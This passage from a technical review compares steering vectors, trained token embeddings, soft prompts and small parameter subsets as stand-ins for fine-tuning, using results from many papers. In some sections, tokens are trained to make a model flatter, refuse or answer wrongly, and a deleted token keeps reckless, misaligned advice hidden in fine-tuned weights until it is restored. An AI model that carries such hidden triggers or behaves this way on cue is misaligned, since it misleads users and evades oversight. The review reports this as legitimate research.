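A vector at the end of the second-to-last layer is harder to interpret, because one more layer processes it. The group traced its effect by patching, which means inserting the same trained vector at different points and measuring how much of its benefit remains. If $X$ is the stream entering the last layer, the layer computes

$$Y = X + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(X)), \qquad Z = Y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(Y))$$

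Adding the vector to $X$ lets every later component respond to it. With $Y$ instead, the attention does not receive the vector, and with $Z$, neither the attention nor the MLP receives it.

| Vector added to | Components that can respond | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | Attention, MLP, unembedding | Full gain | Full gain |
| $Y$ | MLP, unembedding | Over half of the gain | About 70% of the gain |
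| $Z$ | Unembedding | About the same score as the last-layer vector | About the same score as the last-layer vector |

The MLP and the unembedding produce most of the benefit in both models. To find the source of the rest, the group let a single query, key or value projection in one attention head read the steered stream. In Qwen, no query or key projection made much difference, but the value projection of one head recovered all of the remaining benefit. The head therefore acts as a value bias, adding one more constant before the MLP without changing where the model attends.

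In Llama, no single projection closed the gap, and neither did steering one whole head, so several heads seem to contribute together. But a new vector trained directly after the attention, bypassing it, scored 19.9, against 20.1 for the original. In Qwen, the new vector scored 38.8 and the original 36.9. Even if Llama's attention helps to process the original vector, training can find another that works about as well without it.

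The Qwen vector's effects on the text are also fairly mundane. It promotes "To" at the start, favors "calculations" over "solution" in one example, and makes line breaks and Python comment markers more likely. The paper suggests that these choices may keep the model from ending its answer too early.

These results cover only the last layer. The vectors that work best are in the middle of the network, where a dozen or more layers of attention can respond to them, and their mechanisms are harder to identify, according to the paper. The finding that attention patterns hardly matter can't be assumed to apply to these vectors.

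### Different layers, similar results

Vectors at many different layers reach similar scores, but the paper concludes that they rely on different mechanisms. In the drift measurements described earlier, the shift from an early vector ends up almost at right angles to the vectors trained at later layers. This is evidence against the early vector turning into the later ones as it passes through the network.

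The vectors' effects at the end of the network are much more alike. The group averaged the shift that each Qwen vector caused in the final state of the stream. The average shifts from any two vectors below the last layer had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, and those from layers 0 to 17 and layers 18 to 26 formed two closer clusters. The last-layer vector's average shift had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. Most of the vectors therefore seem to produce a similar average change in the output, but in different ways.

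The paper notes that two vectors at right angles can also have the same effect on behaviour. To check for this, the group trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be at right angles to the originals. The new vectors did worse, and a third set did worse still. Cai and colleagues found a much smaller decline. On science questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their first set of vectors scored 67.5%, and their eighth set, at right angles to the previous seven, scored 62.0%. They trained vectors at 16 layers together and by imitation, whereas the other group trained one layer at a time on rewards. Either difference could explain the disagreement. For now, right angles between two vectors are weak evidence that they work through different mechanisms.

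### Moving vectors between related models

If training finds directions that the base model already uses for reasoning, those directions should also work in closely related models. The group tested this by adding the all-layer vectors trained on one model (the donor) to another model of the same size and family (the recipient). In the table, scores are scaled so that 0 is the recipient's score without vectors and 1 is its score with its own vectors.

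| Family | Models A and B | A's vectors added to B | B's vectors added to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base and Instruct | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base and Math | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instruct and Math | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base and Instruct | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base and Math | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct and Math | 0.05 | -0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base and Instruct | 0.74 | 0.28 |

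Most vectors transfer partly. The one negative value reflects a drop of about one point: Qwen2.5-7B Instruct scored 35.8 without vectors and 34.8 with those of the Math model. The value looks large because even the model's own vectors raised its score only to 38.9.

In all three families, the base model's vectors helped the instruction-tuned model more than the instruction-tuned model's vectors helped the base model. A plausible reason is that a base model has to learn both to present an answer properly and to solve the problem, while an instruction-tuned model needs less help with presentation. The instruction-tuned model's vectors would therefore lack something the base model needs.

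Transfer between the Llama models depended on the prompt. For the results in the table, both models used a prompt that describes a conversation and asks for the reasoning and the answer inside separate tags. In the main experiments, the instruction-tuned model had used a different prompt, which tells it to reason step by step and box the answer. When the group repeated the test with that prompt for the instruction-tuned model, the transfer disappeared. The base model's vectors changed the instruction-tuned model's score from 11.8 to 11.7, and the instruction-tuned model's vectors changed the base model's score from 0.91 to 0.95. So the transferable part of these vectors worked only when the two models shared a prompt, which a general improvement in reasoning should not require.

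### How much of the gain is reasoning?

Qwen2.5-1.5B initially scores 0.63% on GSM8K, and training vectors of 1,536 numbers per layer raises this to 73.84%. At the initial success rate, 64 attempts per problem produced a correct boxed answer for fewer than half of the problems, yet training still achieved most of the improvement from full tuning. The model probably could already solve many of the problems but rarely presented the answer as the grader required, since it is hard to believe that it learned grade-school arithmetic from this training.

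Formatting inflates the recovery fraction because it adds the same points to both methods. Let $b'$ be the score that the untrained model would get if it always boxed its answers, $v$ the score with vectors and $f$ the score with full tuning. The recovery of everything except formatting is then

$$\frac{v - b'}{f - b'}$$

If $b'$ were 60%, for example, the recovery for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K would be 0.73 instead of 0.94. Sinii and colleagues report no test that would determine the true value of $b'$, such as one with a few worked examples in the prompt or a more lenient grader.

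The two models with higher starting scores are more informative. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began at about 29% on both datasets and the instruction-tuned Llama at 66% and 33%, so both could already produce boxed answers at least some of the time. The vectors recovered 88% to 100% of the gain on these models. Formatting therefore can't explain the whole gain, though it may explain part of it.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* shows how much of a measured improvement can come from compensating for the prompt. On a 500-problem test set from MATH, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 34.6% with a prompt that asks for a boxed answer and 7.3% with one that asks for tags. With its own vectors, it scored 55.0% using the second prompt. More than half of that 48-point improvement only made up for an unsuitable prompt.

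Sampling temperature matters too. At a temperature of 1, the setting for training and for most of the tests, the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Over an answer of several hundred tokens, even a small chance of a bad token at each step leads to many failures. Greedy decoding avoids this by always taking the most likely token. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens, which has a similar effect. The paper's appendix includes average scores for both settings:

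| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampled | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sampled | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Full tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |
| Vectors in all layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | – |

(The appendix also has a greedy score for Llama's vectors, but that row repeats the sampled results exactly, apparently by mistake.)

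Switching the untrained model from sampling to greedy decoding requires no training and raises its score by about 10 points for both Qwen and Llama. That is a third of the gain from full tuning measured with sampling for Qwen, and two thirds for Llama. For Qwen, the recovery fraction falls from 0.97 with sampling to 0.84 with greedy decoding, because greedy decoding helps the untrained model much more than the trained ones.

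With greedy decoding and the opening word combined, the untrained Qwen scores about 35, more than twice its sampled score. Full tuning adds about 11 points to this, and the vectors add about 7. By this stricter measure, the vectors recover roughly two thirds of the gain from full tuning, which is still a lot for one constant vector per layer.

Whether those last points count as "reasoning" depends partly on the definition. Starting with "To" leads the model to write out a solution it might otherwise have skipped, so the effect is more than formatting. Still, the untrained model produces that solution when given the first word. The 7 points beyond that are the best evidence that the vectors do more than get the model started, but the experiments have not yet shown where those 7 points come from.

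### Harder tasks and newer models

No one seems to have published a test of vectors trained only on rewards in a language model larger than 8 billion parameters. For image generation, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that vectors trained only on rewards produced larger gains than reinforcement learning on the model's weights.

The broadest follow-up on language models is the September 2026 study by Cai and colleagues. They used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and tested them on mathematics, science questions, programming and following instructions with checkable constraints. The mathematics included problems from AIME, a hard competition for school students. In Qwen3-4B, they added vectors at only 16 layers, about 41,000 numbers in total, and recovered over 85% of the gain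 on most tasks. All five starting models had already had post-training and used their usual chat prompts, so learning the format should account for less of the gain than it did for the base models in the 2025 experiment.

These vectors were trained by imitation, so the result doesn't show that training on rewards alone would produce them. When the training data came from models whose outputs differed more from the student's own, full tuning did best, LoRA second and the vectors worst. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which may be why constant shifts can reproduce so much of its effect.

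*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) trained a steering vector on rewards in newer base models, but it trained the weights too. Its method beat GRPO, the standard algorithm for this kind of reinforcement learning, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. Removing the vector after training eliminated about 69% and 83% of the advantage, and the results for two small Llama 3.2 models were similar. The advantage was only a few points, measured by whether at least one of eight attempts was correct. The weights had also adapted to the vector during training, so removing it may hurt performance more than adding it helped.

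The main contrary evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who also included rank-1 LoRA in their comparison of restricted methods. Rank-1 LoRA left their small R1 model at exactly its starting accuracy. However, they did not test bias vectors, and their learning rate of 1e-5 is again a likely cause of the failure. Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors at rates 10 to 50 times higher, and Cai and colleagues needed a rate of 0.1 for imitation, ten thousand times the rate they used for full tuning. Cai and colleagues' vectors also improved the same R1 model. A bias vector trained at Yin and colleagues' setting would probably have failed too, regardless of what it could express.

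## What can be taught through the embedding of a new token?

A new token has an effect only when someone puts it in the prompt, whereas a steering vector acts at every position of every text. The idea of training such a token comes from prompt tuning, a method of training soft prompts that Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced in 2021. A soft prompt usually goes before the whole input, but a new token can appear anywhere in a sentence, like a word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposed using such tokens as neologisms, new words for concepts that people and models have no shared word for. Its first examples controlled the length and diversity of a model's answers.

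### Training a single embedding

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord et al., 2025) is the fullest test of the idea. Its procedure has four steps.

1. Add one item to the vocabulary and one vector to the embedding matrix. The vector starts as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, such as that of "accurate".
2. Take ordinary questions and append a request that contains the token, in the form "Give me a ~short answer".
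3. Pair each question with a response that shows the wanted behaviour and another that doesn't, which is usually the model's default answer.
4. Compute a loss on these responses, backpropagate it through all the frozen layers, and update only the new vector.

The simplest loss is the negative log-probability of the wanted response. Hewitt and colleagues got better results from a preference loss called APO-up. Let $p$ be the model with the current embedding, $p_0$ the model before training, $y_c$ the wanted response, $y_r$ the other one, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss is

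$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_c)}{p(y_r)} - \beta\log\frac{p_0(y_c)}{p_0(y_r)}\right) - \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_c)}{p_0(y_c)}\right)$$

The first term raises the probability of the wanted response relative to the unwanted one. Training could achieve this while making both responses less likely, as long as the unwanted one fell faster. The second term discourages lowering both.

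In this version the model can read the new token but not produce it, so there is no new row in the unembedding matrix.

### Seven behaviours in Gemma

Hewitt and colleagues trained one token for each of seven behaviours in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. A stronger model wrote three target answers to each of 700 questions, and the test used 100 other questions. "Gap closed" in the table is the recovery fraction with the training data's score in place of a fully tuned model's, so it measures how well the model imitates the data rather than how it compares with tuning every weight.

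| Behaviour | Measure | Gemma by default | Training data | Gap closed by the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Words | 778 | 1,512 | 36% |
| Short answers | Words | 787 | 90 | 105% |
| One-sentence answers | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | Share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 103% |
| Flattery | Rating, 1 to 10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% |
| Refusal | Rating, 1 to 10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% |
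| Wrong answers | Rating, 1 to 10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% |

The one weak result is for long answers, where the token added about 260 words but matching the data required adding over 700. This may be because the token's share of attention shrinks as the answer grows, but nobody has tested that explanation.

Most of these behaviours are easy to request in English, so they are not a demanding test of what an embedding can hold. Five concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, are a little harder. One requires the model to mention islands and use related words in answers on any subject. The token scored about as well as the training data on four of the five. Hewitt and colleagues also tried defining the seven behaviours with ten examples in the prompt. That worked quite well for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, but fell far short of the trained embedding for Gemma.

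They then trained three tokens together: one for shorter answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer. The last property has no everyday name. The next table compares using the tokens with using a prompt with five examples. Each score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the requested properties, so failing at one of them makes the whole score low.

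| Requested properties | Five examples in the prompt | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| More numbers | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| More probable | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short, more numbers | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short, more probable | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| More numbers, more probable | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Training helps mainly with the property that is hard to convey by example. The table is weaker evidence on whether tokens can be combined freely, because the training data included a combined request whenever a response had several of the properties.

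### Asking the model what the token means

Since the rest of the network is unchanged, one can ask the model in plain English to explain the new token. Asked about the token that produces wrong answers, Gemma described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although no training example had described the behaviour. To check such descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the token in the prompt with the description and measured whether it had the same effect.

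Some descriptions that look wrong pass this test. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for the one-sentence token. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 to 4. Single words usually worked less well, and the best synonym for each behaviour closed 39% of the gap on average. For fuller descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions about each token, and Gemini condensed each set of answers into one prompt. These prompts closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the tokens themselves.

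The 83% probably overstates how well Gemma can explain its tokens. The questionnaire prompts also asked for an answer in the token's style, so Gemma's replies displayed the behaviour, and Gemini could have simply described that behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like". The test also measures a description's effect rather than its accuracy. The wrong-answer token was trained on deliberately incorrect answers, but its prompt included an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. The prompt still closed 127% of the gap, because gibberish is not a correct answer.

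In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) got much less consistent descriptions from larger models. They trained a token for reckless sports advice in three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters and asked each to define it in one word. Qwen's answers included "risky" and "careless", but its most common answer was "imbalance". Gemma most often answered "understand" and OLMo "entity".

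Their pilot runs on smaller Qwen models suggest that a model can learn to produce a behaviour on request without learning to use the new token as a word for it. Tokens trained only on requests like "Give me a … answer" failed in 11 of 12 settings when the model had to recognize the concept in a text or say which of two texts showed more of it. Training on recognition and comparison questions fixed most of the problem.

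### Is the comparison with LoRA fair?

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new tokens with rank-8 LoRA on Mistral-7B-Instruct, training both on the same 1,030 questions with the same loss and learning rate. The two behaviours were answering in under 50 words and writing for schoolchildren, and a language model rated the second from 1 to 10.

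| Method | Trained numbers | Mean length in words | Gap closed | Child-friendliness | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 303.1 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Written instruction | 0 | 54.7 | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
| One new token | 4,096 | 53.0 | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| LoRA | 3,407,872 | 346.3 | -16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |

The LoRA model's average response was far too long because some responses repeated themselves until they hit the 2,000-token limit. Its median response had 75.5 words, which closes 86.9% of the gap.

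Using the same hyperparameters for both methods favours whichever one they happen to suit. Both used a learning rate of 1e-4. An Adam-type optimizer changes each trained parameter by about the learning rate, so the length of the whole step grows with the square root of the number of parameters. LoRA had 832 times as many, which makes its steps about 29 times as long. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two kinds of parameter also affect the model differently, but it shows that equal learning rates do not mean equal changes. Bias-only tuning in He's work also needed a much higher learning rate than full tuning. The looping responses suggest that the LoRA run went wrong in training, and Park and colleagues say they did not look for LoRA's best settings.

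The two methods also performed different tasks. The token model received an explicit request at test time, while the LoRA model received only the question and had to answer in the new style by default. The experiment supports the claim that a token can compete with an untuned LoRA.

The row for the written instruction shows that Mistral already followed the English instructions used to generate the training data, about as well as it followed the token in one case and better in the other. When both tokens were in the prompt, the child-friendliness score fell to 4.1, or 23% of the gap.

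### Learning a token from definitions

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a new token on definitions of a behaviour rather than examples of it. They had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. They replaced all 102 occurrences of the word with the new token and trained its embedding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by ordinary next-token prediction. They then told the model either to generate the token's concept or not to, and had it answer 1,000 HotpotQA questions from memory. These questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

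| System prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| "Do not generate" the token | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| "Do not generate hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| All the definitions, with the same prohibition | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |
| "Generate" the token | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |

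Forbidding the token reduced hallucinations by 6.8 points, but correct answers fell by 7.5. The model declined more questions without getting better at choosing which ones to decline. The token had captured part of the concept, because asking for it lowered accuracy among attempted answers by 12 points, but it did not enable the model to tell in advance which answers would be wrong, as the task required. The ordinary English word and the full definitions did no better, so the limitation is probably in the frozen model rather than in the embedding.

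### Longer prompts and reasoning

All these models were already instruction-tuned and could follow a request of the form "give me a … answer", so the new token's embedding only had to supply the adjective.

Training more vectors can teach a model much more, at least if it has already had supervised tuning. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. They froze the earlier checkpoint and trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to imitate correct responses from the later one. The prompt recovered at least 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning in 22 of 23 settings, which covered mathematics, programming and multi-step agent tasks. With the prompt, Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 24.9% to 45.7%, slightly above the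 later checkpoint's 44.1%.

The exact fractions are a little too high because Zhang and colleagues picked some of the checkpoints by their scores on the same benchmarks. Several of the gains were also small enough to make the fraction unstable. The highest fraction, 200%, comes from a gain of 2.6 points. A prompt of 256 vectors in a model of width 4,096 has about a million parameters, eight times as many as one bias vector per layer in the 8B Llama. But the prompt can be much shorter. On one mathematics model, 32 vectors recovered 90.0% and 256 recovered 93.1%.

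Zhang and colleagues also measured the difference between the same model's next-token probabilities and those of the reinforcement-learned model on the same text, and found that the soft prompt removed 86.8% of it. The prompt mostly made question marks, "But" and "Check" more likely, and "So" and "Thus" less likely, so that the model stopped to check intermediate results. Written instructions to check and verify removed at most 2.1% of the difference, although English instructions had worked as well as a trained token for producing short or child-friendly answers.

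They also restricted which tokens could attend to the soft prompt. 80% of the improvement remained when only the response could attend to it, compared with 33% when only the question could. The prompt therefore works mostly by directly influencing each step of the answer, rather than by changing how the model reads the question. This fits the earlier algebra for prefixes.

### The same methods on a base model

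Nobody appears to have published the most important experiment here, which is to add user and assistant markers to a base model, train only their embeddings on conversations, and see whether the model then behaves like an assistant. The closest evidence is mixed, and the simplest version of the method performs poorly.

In *Aligner*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023) report that ordinary prompt tuning of their Llama models never produced meaningful responses, despite many attempts. An eight-vector soft prompt trained by He also apparently changed nothing in a T5 model that had not been instruction-tuned. Poor training settings can cause such failures, so neither result proves that prompt tuning would fail with better ones.

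Zhou and colleagues' own method succeeded on the base versions of Llama-2. It trains one vector $p$ and lets every layer attend to it, separately from the rest of the text. With only one vector to attend to, the softmax always gives it a weight of 1, so layer $\ell$ adds

$$\beta_\ell\, W_V^\ell\, p$$

to its attention output, where $\beta_\ell$ is a learned gate. As Zhou and colleagues point out, this is a constant shift. The "token" is therefore a set of value biases, one per layer, all derived from a single shared vector, and it belongs with the bias methods. It has about 5,000 parameters, including the gates.

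After the 7B model was trained on the Alpaca instructions, GPT-4 compared its answers to 80 questions with those of a LoRA model. The shared vector's answers won 20 comparisons, lost 26 and tied 34. On the 13B model they won 16, lost 31 and tied 33. These results are close for so few parameters, although there is no score for the untrained models. The difference was larger on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing gives 25%. The 7B base model scored 25.6%, the shared vector 28.7% and LoRA 35.3%, so the vector gave about a third of LoRA's improvement.

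Zhou and colleagues conclude that models handle the form of an answer separately from knowledge and reasoning. Part of their argument is that one vector is too small to retain any knowledge. That part is weak, because Sastre and Rosá describe earlier experiments, including their own, in which a single trained embedding made a frozen model reproduce a long text word for word. A vector trained on Alpaca probably stores few facts, but the reason is its training rather than its size.

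The best evidence on reasoning in base models comes from Xu, Chen and Chen's *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026). They froze Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base and used reinforcement learning to train a pool of soft prompts, with an extra reward for prompts that lead to distinguishable solutions. They report gains of up to 10.57% in average accuracy over standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of the methods they compared also trained only soft prompts, so that figure is not a recovery fraction. Each prompt also began as an English description of a reasoning strategy, written by GPT-5.4. In a preliminary test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, such descriptions improved results without any training.

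Existing tokens can be as effective as new ones when used in the right place. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can do nearly as well as its reinforcement-learned version when the researchers choose the two tokens that open its answer. The paper examines associations between those tokens and reasoning in the pretraining data as a possible cause. The effect resembles that of starting an answer with "To", and suggests that some reasoning tasks may not need a new embedding.

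### When the weights are trained as well

Developers who add role markers to a chat model normally train all of its weights at the same time as the markers. The markers clearly affect the finished assistant's behaviour, but the part that responds to them could therefore be anywhere in the network. The experiments by Africa and Holmes help to locate it, although they concern unwanted behaviour.

Africa and Holmes build on inoculation prompting, which deals with harmful examples in training data. Developers put an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." before each harmful example. The model learns to connect the behaviour with the instruction and shows it less when the instruction is absent. The weakness is that any user can type the instruction. Africa and Holmes therefore replace it with a new token. They first train the token's embedding and output row while the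 rest of the model is frozen. They then fine-tune the model with LoRA, using the token as the entire system prompt for the harmful examples, and delete the token before release.

After the ordinary version of the method, typing the English instruction made 32% of Qwen3.6-27B's answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with 0.1% after the new version. When Africa and Holmes restored the deleted token, the reckless advice returned. The fine-tuned weights had kept the behaviour, and the token only triggered it.

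A control shows that the switch doesn't need a trained embedding. Africa and Holmes repeated the fine-tuning with a token whose embedding was a frozen copy of the one for the word "thing". On a danger scale from 0 to 1, this token raised Qwen's score 0.52 above the base model's, and typing the word "thing" itself raised it by 0.47. So a marker that means nothing in particular can come to control a behaviour if it consistently precedes that behaviour while the weights are being trained. Role markers could gain their power the same way in ordinary post-training.

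The trained token raised the log-probability of a reckless answer, relative to a safe one, by only 0.6 to 1.6 nats on the frozen Qwen (one nat multiplies the relative probability by about 2.7) and had no effect on the frozen Gemma. After fine-tuning, the token raised this log-probability by 32 to 72 nats across the three models.

Africa and Holmes also compared the activations that the token produces with those from about 1,000 typed prompts. Before fine-tuning, the distance in OLMo from the token's activations to those of the nearest typed prompt was 1.3 times the typical gap between typed prompts. After fine-tuning, it was 22.4 times. Yet OLMo's trained embedding had stayed close to that of "thing", with a cosine similarity of about 0.77. The separation is therefore in the fine-tuned model's activations and hardly visible in the embedding.

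Training the embedding first still made a difference. When the token was set to a random vector instead, typing the single letter "z" brought back some of the reckless behaviour in Qwen. But a token's effect in a fully tuned model is no evidence that training its embedding alone would have produced the same behaviour.

### Adding a whole layer at the input

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) also freeze the original network and change what enters it, but they train far more parameters. They insert a complete extra layer between the embeddings and the first layer. Its output matrices start at zero, so at first it passes its input through unchanged. They train only this layer, using DPO, a form of preference tuning that learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses. By their count, the layer amounts to 2% of Llama-3.1-8B, or roughly 40,000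 times as many parameters as one token embedding.

They again started from an instruction-tuned model, which they had trained from the base version. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, was 3.1%. Full DPO raised this to 20.2% and the added layer to 20.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, the starting model scored 3.6%, full DPO 26.2% and the added layer 24.4%, which gives the layer a recovery fraction of 0.92.

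Zhu and colleagues describe the layer as mapping unaligned embeddings to aligned ones. Because the layer has its own attention and MLP, how it changes a word's embedding depends on the words before it. It can compute functions of the input that the frozen network did not compute, which a single new embedding cannot do before the frozen layers process it. The layer's success shows that a change near the input is enough for preference tuning, but not whether that change reuses old features or builds new ones.

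The position of the trained layer does seem to matter. When Zhu and colleagues trained one of the 8B Llama's original layers instead, the model scored 24.8% on Arena-Hard with the bottom layer trained and 8.2% with the top layer trained. A change at the bottom passes through all the layers above it, as a new token's embedding does. However, the added layer did not match full tuning everywhere. On the second turn of a conversation, Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.01 out of 10 before preference tuning, 7.80 with full DPO and 6.70 with the added layer. Zhu and colleagues blame the preference data, which contained only single-turn exchanges, but full DPO improved the score using the same data.

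## Would any small set of parameters do as well?

Tuning only gains, biases and new-token embeddings may recover so much of the effect of post-training because these parameters sit at influential points in the network, or because post-training needs so few adjustable parameters that almost any small set would work. Controls on BERT gave some support to both explanations. Tuning randomly chosen parameters achieved much, but not all, of what tuning the same number of biases or LayerNorm parameters did.

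### Parameters chosen at random

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) trained randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the gap between the pretrained and the fully tuned model this recovered. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across task formats, domains, model sizes and model families, and in reasoning models.

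A logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off, fits their results. With the number of parameters $n$ on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

$$R(n) = \frac{1}{1 + (n_0/n)^k}$$

where $R$ is the recovery fraction, $n_0$ is the number of parameters that recovers half the gap, and $k$ sets the steepness. As an illustration, suppose that 100 parameters recover half the gap and 10,000 recover 95%. Then $k$ is about 0.64, and 131,072 random parameters, as many as one bias vector per layer in the 8B Llama, would recover 99%. If real models behave like this, a recovery of 0.9 from bias vectors is no evidence that biases are special.

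In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train random subsets of the parameters of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics and on sorting names alphabetically. They drew 20 subsets of 1% that hardly overlapped, and nearly all of them matched or beat full tuning. Scores held up down to about 0.05% of the parameters, fell sharply at 0.01% and collapsed below that.

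On the 1.5B model, 0.05% is about 770,000 parameters and 0.01% is about 150,000. Sinii and colleagues trained bias vectors with only 43,000 numbers in the same model (28 layers of width 1,536), yet these recovered 0.94 of the gain on GSM8K and exceeded it on MATH. One bias coordinate therefore seems to do as much as several randomly chosen weights. This is probably because a bias shifts its coordinate by the full amount at every token, while changing one weight by $\delta$ adds only $\delta x_j$ to one output, and the input $x_j$ may be close to zero most of the time. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained differently. The runs with random subsets also often collapsed, so the 0.01% threshold may reflect unstable training as much as a lack of parameters.

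Adewuyi and colleagues ran a control in which every subset held 1% of the parameters. Random subsets did better than subsets confined to the first or the last layer, so it helps to spread the trained parameters through the network. This result counts, at least in part, against their conclusion that the number of trained parameters matters more than which ones they are.

The choice of parameters also mattered in a control experiment on CLIP, the image encoder used in the gains-only image assistants. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) starts from fully tuned models, keeps the changes to some weights and resets the others. Keeping the changes to the value and output matrices of attention preserved 48% to 82% of the improvement in loss, compared with 26% to 61% for random selections with the same number of weights in each layer. However, the parameters whose changes are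 worth keeping after full tuning may differ from those worth training alone.

Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the success of random subsets to the small steps of reinforcement learning. Each step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, so only a few directions in the space of all weights matter, and a large enough random subset can approximate them. They estimate about 44 such directions from the gradients of the 0.5B model on the sorting task. This estimate can't explain why training fails with 0.01% of the parameters, which is still 49,000 in that model. But if a few dozen directions are enough, it should be possible to train far fewer numbers by using each one to adjust many weights together.

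### Thirteen numbers that change every layer

This is how TinyLoRA, the method behind the 13-parameter result of Morris and colleagues, works. It begins with a singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into separate channels. Each channel reads the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a strength (the singular value) and writes it along one direction of the output. TinyLoRA takes the $r$ strongest channels of each matrix $W$ and adds this correction to the matrix:

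$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,M\,V^\top \qquad\text{with}\qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

The main experiments use $r = 2$. For each token, $V^\top$ projects the input onto the two strongest input directions, which gives two numbers. The fixed, random two-by-two matrices $P_i$ mix these numbers in proportions set by the coefficients $v_i$. $\Sigma$ then scales the results by the strengths of the two channels, and $U$ maps them to the two output directions. Only the $v_i$ are trainable, and the model is unchanged when they are all zero.

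Matrices can share coefficients. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, or 196 in total, so 13 numbers amount to about one for every 15 matrices. Raising one number changes every matrix in its group, each in a different way because their channels differ. Training therefore alters every matrix in attention and the MLP, but it can adjust their billions of weights in only 13 independent ways.

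With $r = 1$, the formula multiplies the strength of each matrix's strongest channel by a trainable factor. A gain is similar, but it scales a coordinate instead of a direction the matrix already uses. In tests on 3B models, raising $r$ from 1 to 2 helped only modestly, and larger values hurt.

Using reinforcement learning on GSM8K, Morris and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters, and to 95% by training 120. The size of the gain is in doubt because their other table lists the same model's untrained score as 88.2%. The 76% might be a mix-up with the 3B model, whose untrained score in that table is exactly 76.0%.

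GSM8K is too easy for this model to be a decisive test. With the higher baseline, full tuning reaches only 91.7%. The average over six mathematics benchmarks leaves more room for improvement, and the next table gives recovery fractions calculated from it. The untrained and fully tuned scores come from another group's runs.

| Starting model | Untrained | Full tuning | 13–16 parameters | 196–252 | 392–504 | 100,000–130,000 |
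|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 48.0 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
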